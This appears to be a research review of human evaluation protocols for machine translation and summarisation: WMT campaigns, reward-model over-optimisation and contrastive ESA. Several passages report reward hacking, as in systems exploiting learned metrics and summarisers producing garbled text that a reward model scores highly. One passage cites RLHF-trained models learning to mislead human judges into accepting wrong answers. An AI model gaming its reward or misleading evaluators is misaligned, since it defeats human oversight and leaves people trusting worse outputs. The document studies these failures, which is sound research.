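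The metrics made a serious mistake about language variety. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave its five highest scores to the five machine systems that people scored highest. One of the five was GPT-4.1 itself, so its scores may have been biased towards its own output, but it also rated the other four highly. None of these systems was in the top five for any of the three learned metrics. Averaging five metrics did not help because the three that made the mistake outweighed GPT-4.1, which had avoided it.

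### Agreement, speed and a second look at Serbian

WMT25 used different groups of annotators for different language pairs. To measure agreement, the organisers gave all annotators for a pair the same control task and calculated the Pearson correlation between their scores.

| Language pair | Annotators | Agreement | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 4 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | 0.17 | 57 |
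| English–Chinese | 39 professional translators or linguists | 0.23 | 96 |
| English–Japanese | 40 professional translators or linguists | 0.28 | 89 |
| English–Russian | 6 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | 0.36 | 68 |
| English–Italian | 7 staff of the AI company Cohere | 0.51 | 101 |
| English–Serbian | 4 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | 0.57 | 89 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | 0.64 | 23 |
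| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 from Toloka's paid expert crowd | 0.96 | 40 |

Neither annotation speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement. The English–Ukrainian annotators spent 0.3 seconds per source word, roughly enough to read the source once at a normal pace. That left very little time to read the translation and mark its errors, unless they had just seen the same source with another system's output. They still agreed far better than the English–Chinese translators, who took four times as long.

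Each system in English–Japanese received 378 annotations spread over 40 people, so much of the individual variation averages out, and the low agreement does not mean the drop there was due to chance. Low agreement is a bigger problem when judging a single paragraph. Czech–German and English–Czech have no agreement figure because each had only one annotator, whose preferences averaging can't remove.

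Moderate agreement did not guarantee careful marking. A machine translation researcher with experience in human translation examined the English–Serbian annotations and found non-existent words left unmarked and correct passages marked as errors. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task called for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error, but the scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. UvA-MT's output was almost entirely in Latin script, so its score may understate the quality of its translations.

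The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, including the human translation. Besides errors, she or he marked "rewards" for passages that kept the meaning in especially natural, idiomatic Serbian. Rewarded passages made up 5.7% of the words in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, 4.2% in the human translation, about 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT, and around 1% or less for the others.

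After the researcher subtracted errors and added rewards, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Shy-hunyuan-MT second, ahead of the human translation and GPT-4.1. Shy-hunyuan-MT also produced five of the 15 translations in which the researcher found no errors. This second evaluation therefore gives no sign that the official Serbian evaluation had missed serious damage from the training reward. However, only one person carried it out, and they did not separate minor from major errors.

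### A MetricX-selected entry at WMT 2026

WMT (2026) planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for the next campaign. People would use a contrastive protocol to evaluate every entry except obviously broken ones.

*In the Blind* describes PseudoRef, an entry meant to produce machine translations that could stand in for missing human references. Seven models translated each document, most of them under several prompts, and the system chose among the results mainly by MetricX-24 score. An earlier version combined MetricX and CometKiwi with no language check, and a language identifier flagged 154 of its 3,277 selected documents as being in the wrong language. Most were real errors, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. The final version subtracted a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all of these cases.

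Human annotators still found a large loss. The table compares PseudoRef with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same segments, grouped by the kind of model that produced the translation the system selected.

| Selected translation came from | Segments | PseudoRef, human score | Difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | −1.4 |
| An open-weight model | 2,541 | 65.2 | −17.3 |

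Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups, so harder documents do not explain the gap. Over all these segments, Gemini scored nearly seven points higher than PseudoRef, although PseudoRef could choose from Gemini's translations. PseudoRef's result was worst for spoken material, which MetricX scored one utterance at a time, while annotators judged the whole passage against the video.

MetricX favoured only some of the open models. It gave three of the five poor average scores, but rated TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rated HY-MT1.5, a later Hunyuan translation model, nearly as highly as those two. People gave the selected translations from TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 average scores of 54.1 and 52.8, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini. *In the Blind* raises the possibility that developers had tuned candidate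 systems on the same metric families used to select their translations. If so, PseudoRef picked translations that already exploited the metric's mistakes.

PseudoRef ranked 13th of 44 systems when the team averaged human scores over all segments, but 20th when the team averaged within each document first. Each spoken passage is a document with only one segment, so averaging by document gives more weight to speech, where PseudoRef did worst. The researchers could not tell from the ESA marks how much of the loss concerned meaning.

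Some developers have since moved away from learned metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, uses a language model to judge adequacy and fluency separately because xCOMET and MetricX no longer match human evaluation well. Tencent's Hunyuan team has made a similar change. Its report *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites WMT 2026 results in which XCOMET-XXL had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.822, compared with 0.890 for the much simpler chrF and 0.924 for the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge.

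The Tencent team now evaluates its models mainly with TransRubric, which has language models mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. Ten annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. TransRubric is more consistent, but the same language models can make the same mistake in every run. The team intends to use it to guide model development as well as measure progress, so future Hunyuan models could come to exploit its errors too.

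## Pairwise preference and an over-optimised summary reward model

The WMT campaigns relied on scores and error marks, while work on summarisation at OpenAI used pairwise preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a metric on people's choices between summaries, then trained summarisers to score well on it. When the training went too far, the predicted preference kept rising, but pairwise comparisons showed that people liked the summaries less. These summaries were so garbled, however, that almost any protocol would have caught the problem. Later experiments tested whether pairwise preference also catches errors in fluent text, with much weaker results.

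### A metric trained on choices

The researchers worked with Reddit posts, mostly requests for advice, and compared their models' summaries with ones the posters had written. They hired labellers through Upwork and two labelling companies, trained them, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A labeller first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, without seeing the post, and then used a nine-point scale to record which was better and how confident they were. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours.

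The metric, called a reward model, reads a post and a summary and outputs a number, *r*. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the labellers' choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r of A − r of B))

When two summaries, A and B, have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each wins half the time. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Like a QE metric, the reward model needs no reference.

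The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the score, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The final models used a β of 0.05, so if training has made a summary 1,000 times more probable, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35 points. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty encourages variety and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable.

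Training with the penalty worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%.

### What happened when the penalty was relaxed

To test how far they could trust the reward model, the researchers trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of it, with different values of β. Labellers compared the output with the posters' summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

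The published examples come from a model with a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final models. One post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Another summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and continued with pleas for help. Nearly the same "compromise offer" wording appears in summaries of posts about a room-mate's rent and a colleague who watches Netflix at work, so it looks like a stock phrase that the reward model happened to score highly.

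According to the paper, these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. A labeller could reject them for their language alone, without checking any facts. The experiment therefore shows that pairwise preference detects gaming that ruins the writing, which is easier to spot than a qualifier dropped from a fluent sentence.

Such garbling is less likely when a system only selects among samples, because selection can only return text that the original model produced, and a good model rarely produces gibberish. This may be why the selected translations in Google's 2024 study read well even when their meaning was wrong. Selection also limits the KL divergence, which is at most about log N − (N − 1)/N when picking the highest-scoring of N samples, or 3.9 for 128 samples. But divergence is only a rough guide to damage. Stiennon and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning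 gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had the higher divergence.

### Agreement fell as the summaries improved

On pairs of summaries from a small model without reward training, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap, so the labellers were about as reliable as the researchers who had designed the task. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria.

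Labellers agreed less often when comparing better summaries. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time when both summaries came from the larger model trained only to imitate, but 60% of the time, with a standard error of about six points, when both came from the best reward-trained model. On the training data, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

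Labellers could still detect small differences when nothing else varied. In one test, some labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, and others compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version about 85% of the time overall, 89% when the edit made the summary longer and 76% when it made it shorter. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher as often as people preferred it when the edit added length, but only 66% of the time when the edit shortened the summary. The model had learned an exaggerated form of the labellers' preference for length.

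### What the separate ratings added

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary containing anything unsupported, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Coherence measured how easy a summary was to understand on its own.

The reward-trained models scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. Across models, the overall rating closely followed coverage, while every model scored highly on coherence. The win rate alone would not have shown that the improvement came mainly from including more of the post. The models had also learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. Adjusting for length also reduced the preference for the larger model over the posters' summaries by about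 five points, to around 65%.

Ratings of three summaries of one post, about an uncertain new relationship, show how the qualities can come apart:

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences of the post | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Poster's own summary | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Larger reward-trained model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An accuracy score of 4 means the summary contains at least one substantial unsupported or contradictory statement, yet the overall score was only one point below the maximum. Poor coverage had a far greater effect. One example can't establish a rule, and a summary of a news article about a toddler removed from a flight got only 3 overall, with 4 for accuracy and 6 for coverage. But the instructions for comparing summaries told labellers to give more weight to capturing the essence of the post and to clarity than to accuracy.

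Labellers can therefore prefer the less accurate summary even if they all see the error. To illustrate this, the researchers chose a comparison of two summaries of a post about a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary wrongly said that she doubted whether to try dresses on, but it covered her other worries. The second was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

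The researchers report separate ratings only for the final models, not the over-optimised ones, so it is unclear whether coverage or accuracy had started to decline before the language deteriorated badly.

### Counting facts instead of rating coverage

A coverage rating depends on what each rater considers important. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, replaced it with a checklist. They split each reference summary into atomic content units, short statements of one fact each. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then checked which units appeared in a system's summary:

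content-unit score = units found ÷ units in the reference

Suppose a reference says the city council approved the plan almost unanimously. The checklist writer might split this into two units, "The council approved the plan" and "The vote was almost unanimous". A summary that calls the vote unanimous contains only the first, so it scores 0.5. The worker has to consider the qualifier because it is on the list.

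This works only if the writer gives the qualifier a unit. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the method because the units have no clear definition, so their content and level of detail vary between writers. The checklist also can't catch invented claims, since it records only which reference facts are present.

Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated from 1 to 5 how well summaries covered the article, alpha was only 0.22. Although they gave ratings rather than making forced choices, each worker scored all the systems' summaries of an article in a single task and could compare them.

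The researchers also collected ratings from workers who had not seen the article and so couldn't have known what a summary left out. Across 12 systems, these workers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of raters who had the article and were supposed to judge coverage. The ratings made with the article had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length and −0.09 with a length-adjusted content-unit score.

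A second comparison included GPT-3, a general-purpose language model:

| Summary | Average words | Rating without article | Rating with article | Content-unit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.295 |
| Human reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | |

GPT-3 had the highest ratings and the lowest content-unit score. Length can't explain why it was rated above BART, because their summaries were equally long on average.

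GPT-3 did not necessarily leave out more of what mattered, because the references came from a news dataset in which Stiennon and colleagues had already found serious flaws. They examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. GPT-3 may have included important facts that the references lacked. Those 20 cases also show that trained labellers can penalise omissions and unsupported claims when these are large enough.

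The near-identical ratings with and without the article are stronger evidence against free ratings of coverage, though a summary's writing may be a fair clue to its content, which would make some correlation legitimate. Liu and colleagues looked at four annotators individually and found that the annotators' ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's ratings with it. Each had rated only about 20 examples, but the result suggests that personal taste affected the ratings more than any shared view of the article did.

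### Confident errors

A smooth summary may also contain false statements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much these affect people's overall judgements. Crowd workers saw two outputs at a time, such as news summaries or product descriptions, and scored each from 1 to 5. Other workers checked the same outputs for ten types of error. A model's refusal to do the task lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the input also lowered it, but by much less.

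The researchers then instructed the language models to write either cautiously or assertively. They checked about 300 outputs themselves, across five writing styles, and compared the results with the crowd's. The table shows the percentage of outputs with each error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent with input, crowd | Inconsistent with input, researchers |
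|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample was small, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but the workers' lower error counts for assertive text don't depend on the researchers' annotations.

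Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. People preferred longer outputs too, until the text became repetitive. Neither finding proves that tone or length caused the higher scores, since better outputs may be more confident or complete. But a system trained on such scores could raise them by changing its tone.

Workers who checked an output for errors before scoring it gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores of workers who had not checked. ESA relies on the same effect. The extra checking doubled the payment per pair from £0.30 to £0.60, and the table shows that workers still missed most factual errors in assertive text.

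### Newer tests on fluent text

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested pairwise judgement. They had a language model write two long factual answers to each question, then planted factual errors in one. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average. When they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time. Across all judgements, including ties, they preferred the answer without planted errors about 63% of the time and the one with them about 19%.

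This is far below the 99.8% in the *REBEAL* test, where the two translations differed only in the planted error and judges could check the source. Here the answers differed throughout, and checking them required outside knowledge. Comparing a selected summary with an ordinary one is more like this case, although judges of summaries have the source.

Some judges may never reach the error. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which words annotators moved the mouse over while comparing two responses. Annotators often decided before they finished reading, and the words they skipped were mostly near the end. On average, they skipped 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Mouse movements are an imperfect record of reading, but annotators are probably less likely to notice a false claim in a response's last sentence than in its first.

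References to sources can make weak claims look better supported. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on answers from search-assisted chatbots, found that irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in preference (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). These biases vary with the setting. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, people preferred correctly attributed citations, and the effect of length was less than half as large as in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no significant effect of length in SciArena votes and a slight preference for fewer citations.

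A bigger change since 2020 is that developers now routinely train models on human preferences, so models can learn to game the human judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether an individual answer was correct. After preference-based training, the answers to reading-comprehension questions were no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong ones rose by 24%, and by 18% for programming tasks. The study did not test pairwise comparisons, but a judge who accepts a wrong answer shown alone has little reason to reject it in a pair.

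Automated help has also improved. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% of the time when it could check claims on the web. Such a tool checks the statements in a text, so it would not detect omissions.

### Omissions in fluent summaries

Medical summaries provide some evidence on omissions. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared one-line summaries by a language model and by physicians without knowing which was which. Some said they rejected a summary because it invented part of the patient's history or left out a heart-rhythm problem that might explain a fall. So reviewers can notice such errors in a single line, but only 55 evaluations included comments, and these don't show how many omissions the reviewers missed.

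Even omissions that raters notice can disappear from an overall result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, reports the same median total of 14 for both kinds of summary. The AI summaries scored significantly lower on completeness, with a median of 4.5 against 5.0, but scored higher on conciseness by the same amount. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared two systems' summaries for 200 hospital admissions. One system usually had fewer omissions of content supported by the evidence, and the other usually had fewer supported additions. In 102 of the 135 admissions where the model gave a clear answer on both omissions and additions, it favoured a different system on each. It showed no significant preference on overall clinical quality.

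Asking directly about omissions avoids this trade-off. In *OmitEHR* (2026), clinicians judged possible omissions that software had found in AI-written summaries, and they could check each one against the patient's complete notes. The clinicians had not treated these patients, so each possible omission came with a short explanation that a language model had drawn from the notes. Even experts may need such help to see why a missing fact could matter.

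Pairwise preference thus works well for detecting text that has visibly broken down. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers gave the lower score to an output written for a different input more than 97% of the time. Omissions in fluent text are much harder to catch, because the judge has to know the source or find the missing fact in the other version, and then give it more weight than style. If both versions omit the same fact, comparing them does not reveal the omission. The win rate is also insensitive to rare omissions. Suppose two systems are otherwise equal, but one drops an important qualifier in one summary out of 20. Even if judges noticed every case and always chose the other summary, the win rate of the system that drops qualifiers would fall only from 50% to 47.5%.

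## Judging several translations side by side

Translations of the same source should have the same meaning, so a difference in meaning between them may point to an error. If one translation says that the council approved the plan "unanimously" and another says "almost unanimously", an annotator who can read the source knows which word to check. An annotator who saw only the first translation would have no such hint, because the sentence reads naturally without "almost". Differences between summaries are weaker evidence of an error, because two good summaries of an article can include different facts.

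Some recent protocols use this advantage without relying on preference alone. Annotators see several translations together but mark errors in each one or score it separately, so they can record a rare omission even when it doesn't change which one they prefer.

### Why WMT stopped ranking outputs

WMT's annotators compared translations with one another for about a decade. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to 2007, when WMT replaced five-point scales with rankings of five outputs, hoping to improve agreement between annotators. Agreement stayed low, and ranking had other problems.

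Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, but a screen with five outputs compares only ten of them. A system often shown with the strongest competitors will lose more often than an equally good system shown with weak ones. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a statistical model that estimates each system's ability from all the comparisons. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and is harder to interpret than an average score. A ranking also can't show whether the best output on a screen is good or merely better than four bad ones.

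Direct assessment avoided these problems by giving each translation its own score, but annotators could no longer compare it with other translations. According to Song and colleagues, direct assessment is reliable when each translation gets at least 15 judgements, far more than WMT collected in 2020.

### Marking errors in two translations at once

Song and colleagues compared three set-ups on news translations from WMT 2023. In ordinary MQM, annotators saw one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they saw two and marked the errors in both. In side-by-side ranking, they only judged whether one translation was better, much better or about the same, without marking errors. The annotators were professional translators, eight for Chinese–English and ten for English–German, and the same three people judged each translation in every set-up.

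| Measure | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

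Annotators agreed more on which of two translations was better when they judged them side by side, but agreement stayed far below the conventional threshold of 0.667. The gain was larger for the top two systems in each language pair, where alpha under side-by-side MQM rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for Chinese–English and from 0.12 to 0.26 for English–German.

The effect of side-by-side MQM also depended on segment length. For the shortest third of Chinese–English segments, which averaged 13 words, it raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.32. For the longest third, which averaged 53 words, alpha fell from 0.20 to 0.17. Side-by-side MQM did help with long English–German segments, but the Chinese–English result suggests it may not help in campaigns like WMT25, whose segments had around 100 words.

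The consistency of error marking changed the most. When an annotator marked an error in wording that two translations shared, the researchers checked whether the annotator had marked it in both. In ordinary Chinese–English MQM, annotators did so only about a quarter of the time. An annotator who marks a major error in one translation and overlooks the same error in the other creates a false difference of 5 points. Such false differences could also have affected Google's 2024 study, where one rater marked all versions of a segment.

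Consistency also improved, though less, for systems that annotators had not seen together. It rose from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' general standards.

The consistency measure ignores any error that the annotator missed in both translations, so it cannot show whether the marking was complete. There is some separate evidence that annotators found more errors when they compared translations. In Chinese–English, they marked more major accuracy errors under side-by-side MQM. Part of the increase came from relabelling some style and terminology errors as accuracy errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that annotators had marked only when they saw two translations. English–German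 showed no similar shift towards accuracy errors.

The order of the work weakens this evidence. The annotators did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and both side-by-side tasks in 2024. By then they had already seen the translations and had another year's experience, either of which could have helped them find more errors.

One Chinese–English annotator marked far more errors than the others under side-by-side MQM. The researchers excluded all of that annotator's segments, which left 220 of 377. Someone who marks that many errors may be careless or unusually thorough.

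### Where ranking and error marking disagree

Song and colleagues deliberately chose ten pairs of systems that xCOMET could not reliably separate. Human evaluation often did separate them. By a count from the results table, ordinary MQM and side-by-side MQM each found a significant difference in six pairs, and plain ranking did in eight. All three set-ups put the systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs. In one English–German pair, xCOMET scored a system that used MBR decoding with BLEU just above its competitor, but people clearly preferred the competitor in all three set-ups.

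Song and colleagues nevertheless consider plain ranking less able to detect subtle differences because it produces so many ties. They cite the one pair of systems whose order changed, ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y for English–German. ONLINE-A was significantly better under both forms of MQM, while ranking put ONLINE-Y slightly but not significantly ahead. Annotators called 37% of these ranking comparisons ties.

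Ties may not be the only reason for such reversals. Suppose one system drops an important qualifier in one segment out of 20, and its competitor is slightly clumsy in three others. With MQM's weights, the first system gets 5 penalty points and the second gets 3. In the ranking, "much worse" adds 2 penalty points and "worse" adds 1, so the first system gets at most 2 and the second gets 3. The system that dropped the qualifier then ranks higher, even though the annotator noticed the omission and gave it the harshest rating available.

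Annotators may simply have agreed on which version read better, so the larger number of significant differences under ranking does not prove that ranking is better at detecting lost meaning. But ranking costs about a third less than MQM.

### Scoring up to four outputs per screen

Side-by-side MQM compares only two translations, but WMT has to evaluate dozens of systems, so Zouhar and colleagues designed contrastive ESA. The annotator sees a source document and several translations in parallel columns. They mark and score every segment of each translation as in ordinary ESA, but in steps of five. The scores are meant to be absolute, so researchers can rank systems by average score without a statistical model.

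The instructions describe five ranges:

| Score | Meaning | Naturalness | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Complete | Fully natural | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Nearly complete, with small inaccuracies | Mostly natural | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Main ideas, with noticeable errors or omissions | Uneven | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Partial and often confusing | Often unnatural | Major rewriting |
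| 0–20 | Largely wrong, missing or incoherent | | A new translation |

An annotator who notices that a translation says "unanimously" instead of "almost unanimously" should give it no more than 80, however well it reads. Annotators must mark invented content as a major error, while the severity of an omission depends on its importance. If a translation is in the wrong language, they mark all of it and score it zero, a rule that might have made the Egyptian Arabic scores at WMT25 easier to interpret. They can return to earlier screens to correct their marks, for instance when a later translation alerts them to an error.

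Zouhar and colleagues tested the protocol with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese segments from WMT25, taken from news, videos and social media. They first compared ordinary ESA with the new instructions while showing one translation at a time. Under the new instructions, annotators took 11% longer and marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The researchers also report a more stable ranking of systems, but the values in their table are nearly identical (0.962 against 0.964).

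The main experiment used nine machine systems and a human translation, plus two duplicates to measure each annotator's consistency. The researchers varied how many outputs appeared on a screen. Each annotator saw all versions of a given document under the same arrangement, and two different sets of annotators each completed the whole task. In the table, disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same translation, and stability is the Kendall correlation between the system ranking from a random subset of the data and the ranking from all of it.

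| Outputs per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | Stability | Marked errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three outputs at once, which took the least time and gave the lowest disagreement between annotators and the highest stability. The benefits don't grow steadily with the number of outputs, and two outputs gave the worst self-agreement. With three outputs instead of one, the time per news segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds, but social media posts took just as long. Annotators said they could handle between two and four outputs at once.

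*HERMeS* (VanHorn, 2026) describes a tool for comparing many translations of the same sentence. Evaluators first sort the translations into four groups, from "Best" to "Poor", and then give each translation a finer score within its group's range. VanHorn used it to compare 13 systems on 100 sentences, but so far reports only informal feedback that sorting first makes the work easier. The tool does not record individual errors.

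### Fewer marks and closer scores

Annotators worked 31% faster but marked 21% fewer errors when they saw three outputs on screen instead of one, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Whether this setup helps detect metric gaming depends on why they marked fewer errors.

At least three explanations are possible. Annotators may have overlooked errors because they had more text to read. They may have stopped marking correct but unusual wording after seeing it in other translations. Or they may have concentrated on differences between the outputs and ignored flaws common to all of them. Zouhar and colleagues did not plant known errors or have experts compile a list of real ones, so their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

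Annotators may disagree less when they see three outputs even if nobody judges more carefully, because their scores tend to move closer together when all scores do. In the published system scores, the average rose from 72.9 with one output to 76.9 with three, and the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by 17%, from 22.4 to 18.7 points. Disagreement between annotators fell by 15%. Stability, which doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, hardly changed.

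With three outputs per screen, scores on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, and scores on different screens by 17.8. The researchers call this calibration, but a similar doubt applies. Annotators may have applied one standard more evenly, but they may also have been less willing to score a faulty translation lower than the others on the screen.

The human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one output at a time and third when they saw three or four. In the official WMT25 evaluation for this language pair, it came first. This is slight evidence in favour of side-by-side judging. Comparison may have made annotators less likely to penalise a human translator's freer wording, which would remove false alarms.

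Showing three outputs side by side did not make the weakness of metric-optimised systems more visible. Yolu and Laniqo, which both used MBR decoding, came last in every arrangement, so one output per screen was enough to expose them. Yolu's deficit relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 14.0 points with one output per screen to 12.4 with three, and Laniqo's fell from 22.4 to 18.7. The scores don't show how much of either deficit came from lost meaning.

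The annotators affected the number of marks more than the arrangement did. In the preliminary test, a different group using the new instructions with one output per screen marked 3.5 errors per segment and took 167 seconds, while the main group marked 1.9 and took 78 seconds. The two tests covered different sets of systems, which explains part of the gap, but the comparison makes it hard to treat any one number of marks as normal for the protocol.

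### How neighbouring outputs affect a score

A translation's score might depend on where it appears on the screen or what appears beside it. Zouhar and colleagues found almost no effect of position. They also tested the effect of neighbouring translations, which they could do because each output of a system appeared with different translations on different screens.

Showing a translation beside similar ones could lower its score, because an annotator who has found an error in one knows what to look for in the next. This effect averaged only 0.2 points. A stronger neighbour lowered a score by about 0.5 points, although one estimate with three outputs per screen was 1.4. These effects are small compared with most gaps between systems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were only 0.6 points apart with three outputs per screen. Assigning neighbours at random prevents a bias for or against any one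 system.

WMT (2026) planned to sample weaker systems less and less as its campaign progressed. This saves money, but the remaining systems are increasingly judged alongside strong ones. If some systems get more of their scores late in the campaign than others, chance no longer fully balances the effect of stronger competitors on scores.

The most serious problem for detecting metric gaming is that all the outputs on a screen may contain the same error, and none of these tests addresses it. If all three have "unanimously" where the source has "almost unanimously", nothing prompts the annotator to look for the missing word, and the agreement between outputs may even be reassuring. The similarity test measured changes in scores, so it would not reveal an error that annotators overlooked on every screen.

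The risk depends on how common the error is. If five of ten systems drop the qualifier and each screen shows three random outputs, an output with the error has a one-in-six chance of appearing only with others that share it. If eight of the ten systems drop it, the chance is 58%. Such shared errors are plausible when many developers select or train with related metrics, as they did at WMT25. When only one of three outputs keeps "almost", the annotator has a reason to check the source, but may also suspect that the odd one out is wrong. MBR decoding also penalizes outliers, but the annotator can avoid this mistake by reading the German source.

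Showing the selected translation next to the same system's greedy output avoids most of this problem, because any error that selection introduced will appear only in the selected translation. If both versions drop the qualifier, selection did not cause the loss, and a rater who overlooks it will score both versions too high but will not miss a difference between them. For a system trained with a metric as its reward, the equivalent comparison needs output from the model before that training, which competition organisers rarely have.

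### Adoption at WMT 2026

WMT adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 campaign. *In the Blind* reports that the published data contain 102,060 annotation items. Annotators rated 49% of the marked errors as major. Only about a fifth of the segment-system combinations had more than one annotation, so most translations have no second set of marks to show what the first annotator missed.

The same annotations served as the correct answers for a new task in which automatic systems had to identify error-free translations, ones a company could publish without further human work. WMT counts a segment as error-free if it scores at least 85 and has no marked errors, but warns that this threshold may not suit scores from other protocols.

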